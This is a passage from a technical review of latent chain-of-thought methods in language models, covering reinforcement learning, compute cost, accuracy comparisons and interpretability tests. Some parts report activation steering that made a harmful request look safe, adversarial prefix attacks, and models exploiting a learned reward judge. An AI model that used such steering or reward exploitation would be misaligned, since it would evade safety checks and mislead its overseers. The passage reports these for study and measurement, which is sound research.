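where P_t is the probability of the sampled token after loop t and the weights ω_t add up to 1. Suppose this probability is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 after four loops. The gradient on the token's score before the softmax is 1 minus its probability, so with an advantage of +1, GRPO applies a push of 0.2 to the last loop's prediction. With equal weights, RLTT applies pushes of 0.225, 0.175, 0.1 and 0.05, the largest of them to the first loop. Training needs little extra computation but more memory, because it has to store the probabilities from every loop.

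They trained Ouro on MATH with both methods. The table shows accuracy for the 2.6-billion-parameter model, with the maximum number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Training | MATH-500 (1,024) | MATH-500 (2,048) | MATH-500 (4,096) | AIME 2024 (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.4 | 67.8 | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| GRPO | 42.4 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 16.7 |
| RLTT | 78.4 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 33.3 |

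GRPO helped a little here, so the earlier failure was not absolute. RLTT's advantage was 36 points with the tightest token limit and 9 points with the loosest, because RLTT taught the model to write much shorter solutions. The AIME scores are low mainly because of the limit, since the starting model had scored 64.7% in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. These results are therefore stronger evidence that a looped model can learn to reach its answers in fewer tokens than that it can learn to solve harder problems.

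The loops became more useful. With two loops, the RLTT model solved 81.2% of MATH-500 within 2,048 tokens, more than the GRPO model solved with four. How RLTT divided credit among the loops made little difference.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

A rising score doesn't reveal which part of a model has improved. Several patterns can help developers find out:

- If exploration has collapsed, attempts at the same question contain nearly identical thoughts and end in the same answer. Most advantages are then zero, and extra attempts add little. After GRPO, Özeren and Assenmacher's Coconut model solved only 2.3 points more of GSM8K with four attempts than with one. Falling entropy alone is weaker evidence. RLTT lowered entropy more than GRPO did, yet its models gained more from extra attempts.
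- If the model ignores its thoughts, answers sampled after different frozen thoughts earn about the same average reward, and thoughts from another problem do as well as the right ones. HybridAgent doesn't show this pattern. Swapping in another problem's thoughts cut the largest model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.2% to 48.6%.
- If the gain is only in the text, reward rises but the new thoughts are no more useful than the old ones. Developers can check by giving the trained model thoughts from before reinforcement learning and seeing whether it keeps its gains. They can also train an answer-only model with the same rewards, a control that the Abstract-CoT experiments lacked.
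- If the model is exploiting a learned judge, predicted reward rises while accuracy on new problems stays flat, as happened with the frozen value head. Coherence rewards that rely on a decoder need the same check.

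## Comparing accuracy and cost with written reasoning

To attribute a gain to latent thoughts, developers have to keep the base model, the training questions and solutions, and the tuning effort the same. They also need baselines that use less compute than a long chain of thought, because latent training often changes the schedule and the number of positions as well as the form of the reasoning.

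### Four rivals for a latent method

The simplest baseline is the same model trained to answer immediately, which shows how much of a score requires no intermediate steps. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report that Llama-3.2-3B without reasoning solves 38.3% of GSM8K and 88.7% of the easier MultiArith word problems. Written reasoning reaches 98.3% on MultiArith, leaving little room for any method to show a benefit. Developers can also disable a trained model's latent thoughts. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports that CODI on Llama-3.2-1B still solved about 30% of GSM8K without them, roughly what answer-only training achieves.

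A control using filler tokens and the same training schedule also tests whether the extra positions or the schedule alone could explain Coconut's accuracy. Coconut beat this control by 10 points on GSM8K but by only 0.4 points on ProsQA.

Comparing latent reasoning with shortened written reasoning tests whether the savings come only from leaving out words. *CIRF* (2026) includes two baselines that shorten written reasoning. In Chain-of-Draft, the model writes terse notes, and TokenSkip drops the less important tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B from *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), averaged over four sets of word problems. CoLaR trains each latent thought to match the average of a group of token embeddings, and RoT ties latent thoughts to images of the written solution.

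| Method | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 54.7 | 0 |
| Full written reasoning | 79.2 | 70 |
| TokenSkip | 73.5 | 40 |
| CoLaR | 50.7 | 37 |
| RoT | 55.4 | 32 |
| Selective Latent Thinking, supervised | 66.2 | 34 |
| Selective Latent Thinking, after reinforcement learning | 72.7 | 33 |

TokenSkip beat the two purely latent methods by at least 18 points at a similar length. Selective Latent Thinking came close to TokenSkip with 17% fewer tokens, but only after reinforcement learning. It also still writes out the parts of a solution that it can't compress reliably. Xie and colleagues ran only their own method and the no-reasoning model themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of these gaps.

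Ordinary fine-tuning can also shorten reasoning. When Yerram and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own correct solutions to MATH, the average length fell from 827 tokens to 350, while accuracy went from 24.0% to 23.8%. A latent method that halves the length of the original model's reasoning has therefore not yet improved on written reasoning.

The last control spends the same compute on several written attempts and returns the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 attempts raised Google's older PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Voting can help even when most attempts fail, as long as the wrong answers differ. If a model solves the car problem 40% of the time and its mistakes vary widely, the correct answer, 120, will usually win. But if the model averages the two speeds half the time, 122.5 will usually win, and extra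 votes make that more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems, so a fair comparison also reports single attempts. The main results of Fan, Xie, Yerram and their colleagues are all for single attempts, so they don't show how the latent methods would compare with voting at equal compute.

### 200 written tokens against six thoughts

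Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters reads a question of 100 tokens and gives an answer of 10 tokens. Before answering, it either writes 200 tokens of reasoning or produces six continuous thoughts. Each token or thought takes one pass through the model, and the pass that reads the question produces the first one. Written reasoning therefore needs 200 + 10 = 210 passes, and latent reasoning needs 6 + 10 = 16, not counting markers.

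Processing one position takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 6 billion here. With earlier results cached, the model processes every position once except the last token of the answer. This comes to 309 positions with written reasoning and 115 with latent reasoning.

Fan and colleagues found that CODI's six thoughts took 88 milliseconds, or about 15 milliseconds each, on a 3-billion-parameter model handling one question at a time. During training, CODI also processes the written solution, and the backward pass roughly triples the arithmetic.

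| | 200 written tokens | Six thoughts | Written ÷ latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| Passes in sequence | 210 | 16 | 13 |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.9 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 2.7 |
| Time for one user | 3.2 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 13 |
| Training passes in sequence, per example | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Training operations, per example | 5.6 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 0.7 |

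The 33-fold reduction in steps gives a 13-fold reduction in time and a 2.7-fold reduction in arithmetic. With one user, the processor spends most of each pass loading the model's weights, so time depends on the number of passes. A busy server handles many requests in each pass, so arithmetic matters more and the time saving falls towards 2.7-fold. If the question had 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic saving would shrink to 1.2-fold. These figures leave out attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, as Wyatt and colleagues point out. Including it would favour the latent model somewhat.

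Latent reasoning saves computation when the model answers questions but adds it during training. At a batch size of 16, Yerram and colleagues found that a CODI training step took about 635 milliseconds whether the sequences had 32 tokens or 128, evidently because the passes had to run one after another. By the count above, each training example takes an extra 2.1 trillion operations, while each question the finished model answers saves about 1.2 trillion. If training went through 385,000 examples ten times, the savings would offset the extra computation after about 7 million questions. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a specialised model might never do so.

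Looping can make a step count even more misleading. Fan and colleagues' system, LOTUS, places 150 extra positions after the question and runs the whole model over all of them six times. Each position is trained to predict one token of the written solution, but at run time the model answers from the hidden states without writing those tokens. When solutions contained only arithmetic, LOTUS finished its reasoning in 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. But six loops over 150 positions make 900 position computations, while a written solution of this kind has about 25 tokens. LOTUS is therefore 2.5 times faster and does roughly 36 times as much computation. With that much computation, the model could write more than 25 short solutions and put their answers to a vote.

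### Accuracy by task

The table compares written reasoning with a strong latent method on each kind of task. Scores are percentages.

| Task and base model | Written | Latent | Latent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA graph search, GPT-2 | 77.5 | 97.0 | Coconut |
| GSM8K, bare arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 54.0 | SIM-CoT |
| GSM8K, bare arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5 | 70.6 | LOTUS with CODI |
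| GSM8K, full sentences, Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 68.1 | LOTUS |
| GSM8K, model's own solutions, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 35.2 | C-MTP |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 53 | 14.5 | CODI |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 80.4 | Latent-GRPO |
| AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 60.8 | Abstract-CoT |

Latent methods have their largest lead over written reasoning on graph search, but most of that lead remains in control experiments that remove the latent thoughts. When Aswal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 on graph problems, CODI scored 99.8% and written reasoning scored 96.8%. CODI still scored 99.8% with its latent thoughts removed.

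On grade-school arithmetic, latent methods are nearly as accurate as written reasoning when the training solutions are short, but they fall behind as the solutions get longer. With the same small number of latent thoughts, they fail on competition problems. Latent-GRPO, which Xie and colleagues use as a baseline, does much better on those problems, but it uses an average of 929 latent steps on MATH-500, compared with 2,982 tokens for written reasoning. Averaged over MATH-500, two years of the AIME, and GPQA, it scored 41.7%, compared with 37.5% for written reasoning trained with GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, the latent version scored lower, at 27.0% compared with 29.9%. Even after reinforcement learning, it scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science test, so its advantage is in mathematics.

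There is little evidence on open-ended instructions. The AlpacaEval result comes from a method that uses discrete symbols rather than continuous thoughts, and a single model judged the responses. On CommonsenseQA, Yerram and colleagues could average larger groups of tokens without the large drops in accuracy they saw in mathematics, which suggests that compression does less harm on tasks with few exact values.

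### Accuracy by model size

Fan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on solutions containing only arithmetic, which separates the effect of model size from that of the training data. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | No reasoning | Written | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
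| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

CODI with SIM-CoT's step decoder achieves nearly all of the benefit of written reasoning on GPT-2, but this falls to 92% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 72% on the 3-billion-parameter one. LOTUS achieves about 95% at the largest size, so the benefit doesn't have to shrink this much as models grow.

Much of the difference seems to come from the number of positions LOTUS has for each written step. It scored 49.7% with one position per step, 67.5% with five, and 70.0% with 25. It also needs enough loops, since a version trained with two scored only 14.6%. The design suits GSM8K, where 99% of solutions have at most six steps. If LOTUS kept one position for each written token, a chain of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 positions on every loop.

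### Exploring options or computing exactly

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain the contrast between graph search and arithmetic by how certain a model is at each step. Their Symbolic Index, I, is the probability of the most likely next token. If Δ is the gap between the model's raw scores for its top two tokens, then

Δ ≥ log(I / (1 − I))

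Noise that narrows the gap by less than Δ leaves the same token on top. A written chain of thought that always picks the top token therefore removes such noise at every step, but a continuous thought passes it on. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance σ² to each of d dimensions and multiplies earlier errors by at most L. After M steps, the expected squared error is at most

dσ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

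For six steps, that is 3.8 times the error of a single step if L is 0.9, and 18 times if L is 1.2. The paper presents this as the exact error, but the assumption about L supports only an upper bound. When L is below 1, the bound levels off as the number of steps grows, at 5.3 times the single-step error for L = 0.9. The theorem shows how errors can build up, but it doesn't prove that a long latent chain must fail.

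Certainty has a cost in exploration. With B sensible next steps, an ideal explorer would give each a probability of 1/B. The model's distance from this even spread, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least

log B + I·log I + (1 − I)·log((1 − I)/(B − 1))

(The paper prints the divergence in the opposite direction, for which the inequality fails with probabilities such as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.) For two options, using natural logarithms:

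| Probability of the top option | Protective gap Δ | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.64 |

At the start of the car problem, a model that gives "Let" a probability of 0.6 and "Average" 0.4 can still use either method. When it computes 4 − 0.5, it should give 3.5 a probability close to 1, so no single probability suits both steps.

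But a model can be uncertain at one step and certain at the next, as ordinary models are in written reasoning, so the conflict within a step doesn't force it to be one or the other for a whole solution. The theorem that written reasoning explores poorly also assumes that the written model's probabilities are sharply peaked, and Zou, Xiong and Liu don't consider voting over several chains. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent thought allows efficient parallel computation, while chain of thought has the advantage of allowing approximate counting by random sampling.

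Experiments support the claim about exactness better than the one about exploration. When Zou, Xiong and Liu added noise to GPT-2, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K began to fall immediately, while accuracy with written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. Xie and colleagues compressed random stretches of Qwen3-4B's written solutions into vectors, and accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. It fell only to 51.8% when they left the numbers as text, but the reasoning was still 80% of its original length.

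The paper also argues that latent training requires a curriculum, because a model trained on its own early thoughts converges on shortcuts. However, the proof assumes that those thoughts are worse than an expert's by a fixed amount, which is most of what it is meant to show. CODI is a counterexample to the broad claim, since it nearly matches the accuracy of written reasoning on GPT-2 without a staged curriculum.

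### Robustness to altered questions

In September 2026, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* tested how easily latent reasoning models can be misled by deliberately changing a question without changing its correct answer. It tested five models on three sets of maths problems and three models on three sets of questions about images, using 100 to 300 questions from each set.

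In the white-box attacks on text, the attacker had access to the model's internals and used its gradients to find three or five tokens that led to a wrong answer when placed before the question. In the black-box attacks, the team added irrelevant sentences containing numbers, and a model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with every added sentence. For images, the attacker changed each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K under the white-box attack. PCCoT refines a fixed set of latent positions in parallel.

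| Model | Original question | Three added tokens | Five added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, written reasoning | 40.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, written reasoning | 77.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| CODI | 56.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| PCCoT | 48.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| CoLaR | 27.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| RoT | 24.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Numbers were especially disruptive. On GSM8K, 70% of the five-token prefixes used against CODI contained numerical tokens, compared with less than 1% of those used against Llama. When the team allowed only non-numerical tokens, CODI's accuracy fell to 26.0% instead of 7.8%. On V*, which tests finding details in images, the accuracy of the three latent models fell from at least 70% to between 0.3% and 6.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they build on, fell from 42.0% to 8.7%, so written reasoning offered little protection on this test.

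The white-box comparison probably exaggerates the difference on text. Gradients can pass through continuous thoughts but not through sampled words, so this kind of attack suits latent models better. The latent text models still lost more accuracy than the written ones under the black-box attack, which doesn't use gradients. But the models also weren't trained equally, since the written baselines were general-purpose models and CODI had been fine-tuned on narrow sets of arithmetic problems, where nearly every number in a question matters. Fine-tuning Llama to write out solutions to the same problems would show how much of the weakness comes from that training.

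### Weak baselines and larger models

Published scores for the same method can differ by more than the gains new papers report. Xie and colleagues give Coconut a GSM8K score of 23.1% on Llama-3.2-1B, taken from the CoLaR paper. For the same model and benchmark, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports about 34%, and Yerram and colleagues give 45.3%, taken from the CODI paper. A new method that scores 40% could therefore appear to beat Coconut by about 17 points or lose to it by about five, depending on which score is used.

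The accuracy of the written-reasoning baseline also varies between papers. With solutions that contain only arithmetic, it is 52.8% for Xie and colleagues, 58.4% for Fan and colleagues and 61.9% for Yerram and colleagues. LOTUS's 57.3% is 1.1 points below Fan and colleagues' baseline and 4.6 points below Yerram and colleagues'. A latent method that matches a model fine-tuned on written solutions may still fall short of the best that written reasoning can do. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average score of written reasoning from 29.9% to 37.5%. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless treats fine-tuning on written solutions as the upper bound for latent methods.

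The tests are also easy. *ReGuLaR* (2026), which introduces a latent method, describes GSM8K and GSM8K-Aug as having limited data and overly simple reasoning chains.

Results on larger models are encouraging for some methods and poor for others. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 78.5% on MATH-500 with 512 latent tokens from a smaller reasoning model, only 0.3 points more than with 256. Ramji and colleagues measured 82.4% for the original Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Latent-GRPO showed that latent steps can beat written reasoning at 7 billion parameters when both are trained with reinforcement learning. HybridAgent extends the evidence to 14 billion parameters, though it writes its tool calls as text. Abstract-CoT extends it to 32 billion, but it uses discrete symbols and was not compared with Qwen3's own thinking mode.

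## Testing what latent thoughts do, and reading them

Suppose a latent model answers the car problem correctly, and its third thought, converted into its most likely token, is "3.5". The model may have worked out the driving time in that thought and then used it. It may instead have calculated the answer directly from the question, since the position that produces the answer can also attend to "4 hours" and "30 minutes". In that case, the 3.5 could be a by-product that no later step uses. A value is decodable if researchers can recover it from a vector, and causally active if changing it through a causal intervention changes the answer.

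### What each test can show

Most of these tests are easier to interpret with a twin problem. In the car problem's twin, the whole trip takes 7.5 hours instead of 4, so the driving time is 7 hours instead of 3.5, and B is 240 km away instead of 120. Researchers can then change the model's thoughts and leave the original question in place:

| Test | If the answer stays at 120 | If the answer changes |
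|---|---|---|
| Delete the thoughts | The model can solve the problem without them | The model needs its thoughts, or at least the extra positions |
| Swap in the twin's thoughts | The driving time came from the question | 240 means it came from the thoughts; any other number means the swap disrupted the model |
| Replace the thoughts with noise of the same size | Their exact content doesn't matter | The content matters, or the model can't handle unfamiliar vectors |
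| Steer a thought towards "7 hours" | The model ignores that direction | A move towards 240 means the direction can control the answer |

A model may use its latent thoughts and still give the same answer when they are deleted, because neural networks often have several routes to the same answer. If the thoughts are instead replaced with an input unlike anything in training, such as a vector of zeros, a changed answer may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Steering experiments need a control that adds a random vector of the same size, because adding a large enough vector will change almost any answer.

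The last test, probing, trains a small classifier called a probe to predict a value, such as the driving time, from a model's thoughts on many similar problems. Probing leaves the model unchanged, so it can show that a value is present but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also do part of the calculation itself. If a thought stores only 4 and 0.5, the probe could learn to subtract them.

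### Thoughts that models can do without

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between questions. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA and compared written reasoning with five Coconut-style thoughts. They then gave the models MMLU exam questions, each with the reasoning from another question chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct before and after the swap, and the percentage that changed.

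| Model | Written, accuracy | Written, changed | Latent, accuracy | Latent, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Up to 23% of answers changed, so the thoughts had some influence, but they evidently contained little that helped the models answer correctly. But ProntoQA consists of simple deductions, so this fine-tuning did not teach the models to put knowledge of law or chemistry into their thoughts. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about tasks a latent model has trained on.

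The team also steered the models by training a probe to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then shifting the hidden states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as safe. GPT-4o judged whether the output changed as intended. Shifting the written reasoning worked in 50% of cases on Llama 3 and 58% on Llama 2, while shifting the latent thoughts worked in 5% and 0%. On Qwen 2.5 the two rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%. A written chain usually has far more positions to shift than the five latent thoughts, which may explain part of the difference.

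In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with Coconut on MMLU questions where C was the correct option 75% of the time. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data. On HotpotQA, they trained it with passages that hinted at the answer. It then scored nearly 100% when a passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a hint, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. They conclude that Coconut encourages shortcuts, but they don't report training a model on the same data with written reasoning throughout, and that model might have learned the same shortcuts.

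### One method, two tasks

Aswal and colleagues tested the effect of deleting latent thoughts when their models did the tasks they had been trained for. The table shows the percentage accuracy of versions of GPT-2 with and without thoughts. In the "mixed stages" version, 30% of training examples came from other stages of Coconut's curriculum.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, no thoughts | GSM8K | GSM8K, no thoughts |
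|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On graph search, deleting the latent thoughts hardly affected most of these models' accuracy. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also found that Coconut and CODI can produce the same answers on logic problems without latent thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy. It fell to 7.7%, below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got by training on answers alone, so the deletion probably also disrupted the model by giving it an unfamiliar input. The mixed-stages model improved without its thoughts. Its training had continued to include examples from early stages, in which the solution appears in text, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps.

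The team then used causal tracing, a more precise kind of swap. They ran a model on one problem, ran it again on a partner problem with a different answer, and repeated the second run with selected hidden states copied from the first. The effect of the copied states is

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_partner

where each KL measures how far the model's predictions are from those in the first run. If copying reduces the distance from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restore the original predictions.

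On ProsQA, copying the latent thoughts restored none of the original output. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together restored more of the original output of Coconut and CODI than copying any other group of positions, although copying a single thought had little effect. In arithmetic, the thoughts can therefore influence the output more than a question that contains other numbers does.

Even on ProsQA, the thoughts could have some influence on Coconut's answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing those directions didn't affect accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. The team concludes that influence is a matter of degree. However, the strongest amplification was by a factor of 100, which is weak evidence of how the model normally works.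 Their main experiments also use a small model with six thoughts.

### Thoughts that carry part of a calculation

The clearest evidence of causally active thoughts comes from a task in which every intermediate value is known. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model to update a number repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁  
s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

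where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the values are 3, then 13, then 66, which becomes 16. The model has to output 16 without writing 13.

When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Access to any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the lost accuracy. They also changed the second input and copied in hidden states from a run with the correct input. Copying the state at the opening marker restored accuracy completely at one layer, while copying the first thought restored about 80% and the second about 70%. When they changed the third input instead, copying thoughts had no effect, but copying the state at the answer position restored accuracy completely. The model evidently used its early thoughts to supply the intermediate value and took the last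 input directly from the question.

The same experiment shows why decoding a value from a thought isn't enough to establish that the answer depends on it. The intermediate value was decodable from all six thoughts, but copying the third or any later thought did nothing to restore the right answer. In those runs, the answer position could probably still read the wrong value from the earlier thoughts. Yet the model could answer correctly with access to only the third thought or only the fourth, so a thought can hold a usable copy of a value even when the answer doesn't depend on that copy.

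The model formed every intermediate value when there were two or three updates, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were decodable. When the modulus was a prime number instead of 50, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. Liang and Pan explain this by how much earlier information the model must retain. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the difference between them no longer matters, whereas multiplying by any nonzero number modulo a prime keeps different values different, so every earlier input continues to matter.

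In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six latent thoughts to zero and let the model recompute the later ones. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K word problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models, but on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle thoughts often had the largest effect, and larger models were less sensitive.

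They also measured how changing one step affected the predictions read from later steps. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. So even latent thoughts that have a causal effect need not translate a written solution line by line.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues more strongly that thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. A linear map could turn the thoughts into vectors resembling the hidden states of written steps. Small edits that pushed an early thought towards the right answer changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method. But removing every thought changed only 10.7%, and replacing them with another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with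 95% for written reasoning. The researchers also used the right answer to choose the direction of the edits. The edits show that changing a thought can change the output, but the swap suggests that this model rarely relied on what its thoughts contained.

### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning makes latent thoughts more useful, disturbing them should harm performance more after that training than before it. *The Weight of Silence* tests this in chess. Qwen3-14B first learned to explain a position under five headings, such as checks and threats, and then choose a move. Coconut's curriculum then replaced the text under the first two headings with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and reduced false claims of checkmate from 19 in 100 positions to none. The share of moves that matched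 a chess engine's first choice stayed at 9% to 10%, about the same as choosing legal moves at random.

The study disturbed the thoughts in the same five ways before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of legal moves. The baseline after training is 58% here because results varied slightly between runs.

| What fills the thought positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
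| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of the same size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference in either column. With 1,000 positions instead of 100, removing the thoughts after reinforcement learning made performance slightly worse, a statistically significant difference, while replacing their content still had no measurable effect. The study concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights and made it more robust to disruption, without making it rely on its thoughts. The evidence for robustness depends on the measure. When the thoughts were replaced with zeros, the model kept a larger share of its legal moves than before training (16% against 2%), but it lost legal moves on slightly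 more boards (49 against 47).

Another run used Gumbel noise so that GRPO could train the thoughts directly, but only 50% of the model's moves were legal. This result leaves open whether better thoughts would have helped, because the training method uses biased gradients.

The model also needed its latent thoughts less than a fully latent model would, because it still wrote out three of its five sections before choosing a move. When the curriculum replaced a third section, the share of legal moves fell to 19%, so training stopped there. Each result comes from a single training run.

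A similar set of tests led to the opposite conclusion for Switch, a latent reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B and trained with GRPO on mathematics. *The Weight of Silence* recounts that replacing Switch's latent thoughts with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, while skipping them lowered it by 19.0 points and replacing them with noise lowered it by 9.5. Switch's developers took this as evidence that the latent steps contribute to the model's reasoning. Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only problems that Switch had solved using latent steps, so disturbing them could only lower the score. Still, the 9.5-point loss from noise is larger than the chess model's, and a model may need to store exact values more for mathematics than for chess.

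### Reading a thought as a list of words

The simplest way to read a latent thought is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer W to a hidden state h to get token probabilities, softmax(W·h). In the car problem, a high probability for "3.5" would suggest that the latent thought encodes that number.

Such signs can appear in models without the proposed mechanism. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) used probing and causal interventions on CODI and reported a cycle in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered ones calculate with them. Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens and found a similar alternation in Coconut and even in a model trained only to write its reasoning. Positions with pause tokens yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely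 in later steps. These controls show that the alternation isn't specific to CODI's training, but they don't refute the results of the earlier study's causal interventions.

The same applies to the apparent breadth-first search on ProsQA. A pause-token model, which feeds no hidden state back, also moved probability towards the correct path. Coconut with an altered curriculum showed the opposite pattern but still scored 96.0%.

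A lens can also mislead when used on its own. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the looped model Huginn short calculations, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer without writing any steps. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships". Their coda lens, which passes the hidden state through Huginn's two output layers before decoding it, produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer".

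Lu and colleagues chose the more readable layer for each lens and followed Huginn through 67 problems it had solved. In 2 × 3 + 1, step-by-step reasoning should make the intermediate result, 6, prominent before the answer, 7. Instead, both became prominent early and the answer was generally ahead, although the order reversed in most examples around the sixth loop. They found little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but they made no causal interventions and looked only at the last position in the text. Huginn also solved only 19% of the original 2,000 problems, so there may have been little multi-step reasoning to find. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and didn't improve further with 256.

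The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026, accounts for the difference between a middle layer and the top one. It computes softmax(W·J·h), where the matrix J estimates how changes at the middle layer affect the final layer. J is averaged over many text positions, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that groups similar hidden states, fits a matrix to each group and gives little weight to groups with poor results. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the J-lens at revealing the intermediate values that models used.

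*The Weight of Silence* checked the J-lens on written explanations before using it on the chess model's thoughts. At layer 28, the J-lens identified the next piece the model would name about 94% of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. On the thoughts, the J-lens produced mostly incoherent words that were much the same for every board. The thoughts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 across boards, before and after reinforcement learning. Such small differences can still carry information, but replacing every thought with an average one did no harm.

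### Training a model to explain its thoughts

A list of likely words is hard to follow even when the lens works. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, introduced Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), which trains one model both to reason in continuous thoughts and to put them into words. The model first produces thoughts z and an answer y to the question x. It then receives only the thoughts and an instruction to explain them, and has to write the reference solution S. In its basic form, the loss is

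L = −(1/|y|) · log P(y | x, z) − (1/|S|) · log P(S | instruction, z)

where |y| and |S| are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the solution. Like SIM-CoT's decoder, the model can't see the question while it explains, so any numbers it regularly gets right must come from the thoughts. An earlier method, Heima, uses separate decoder models for this.

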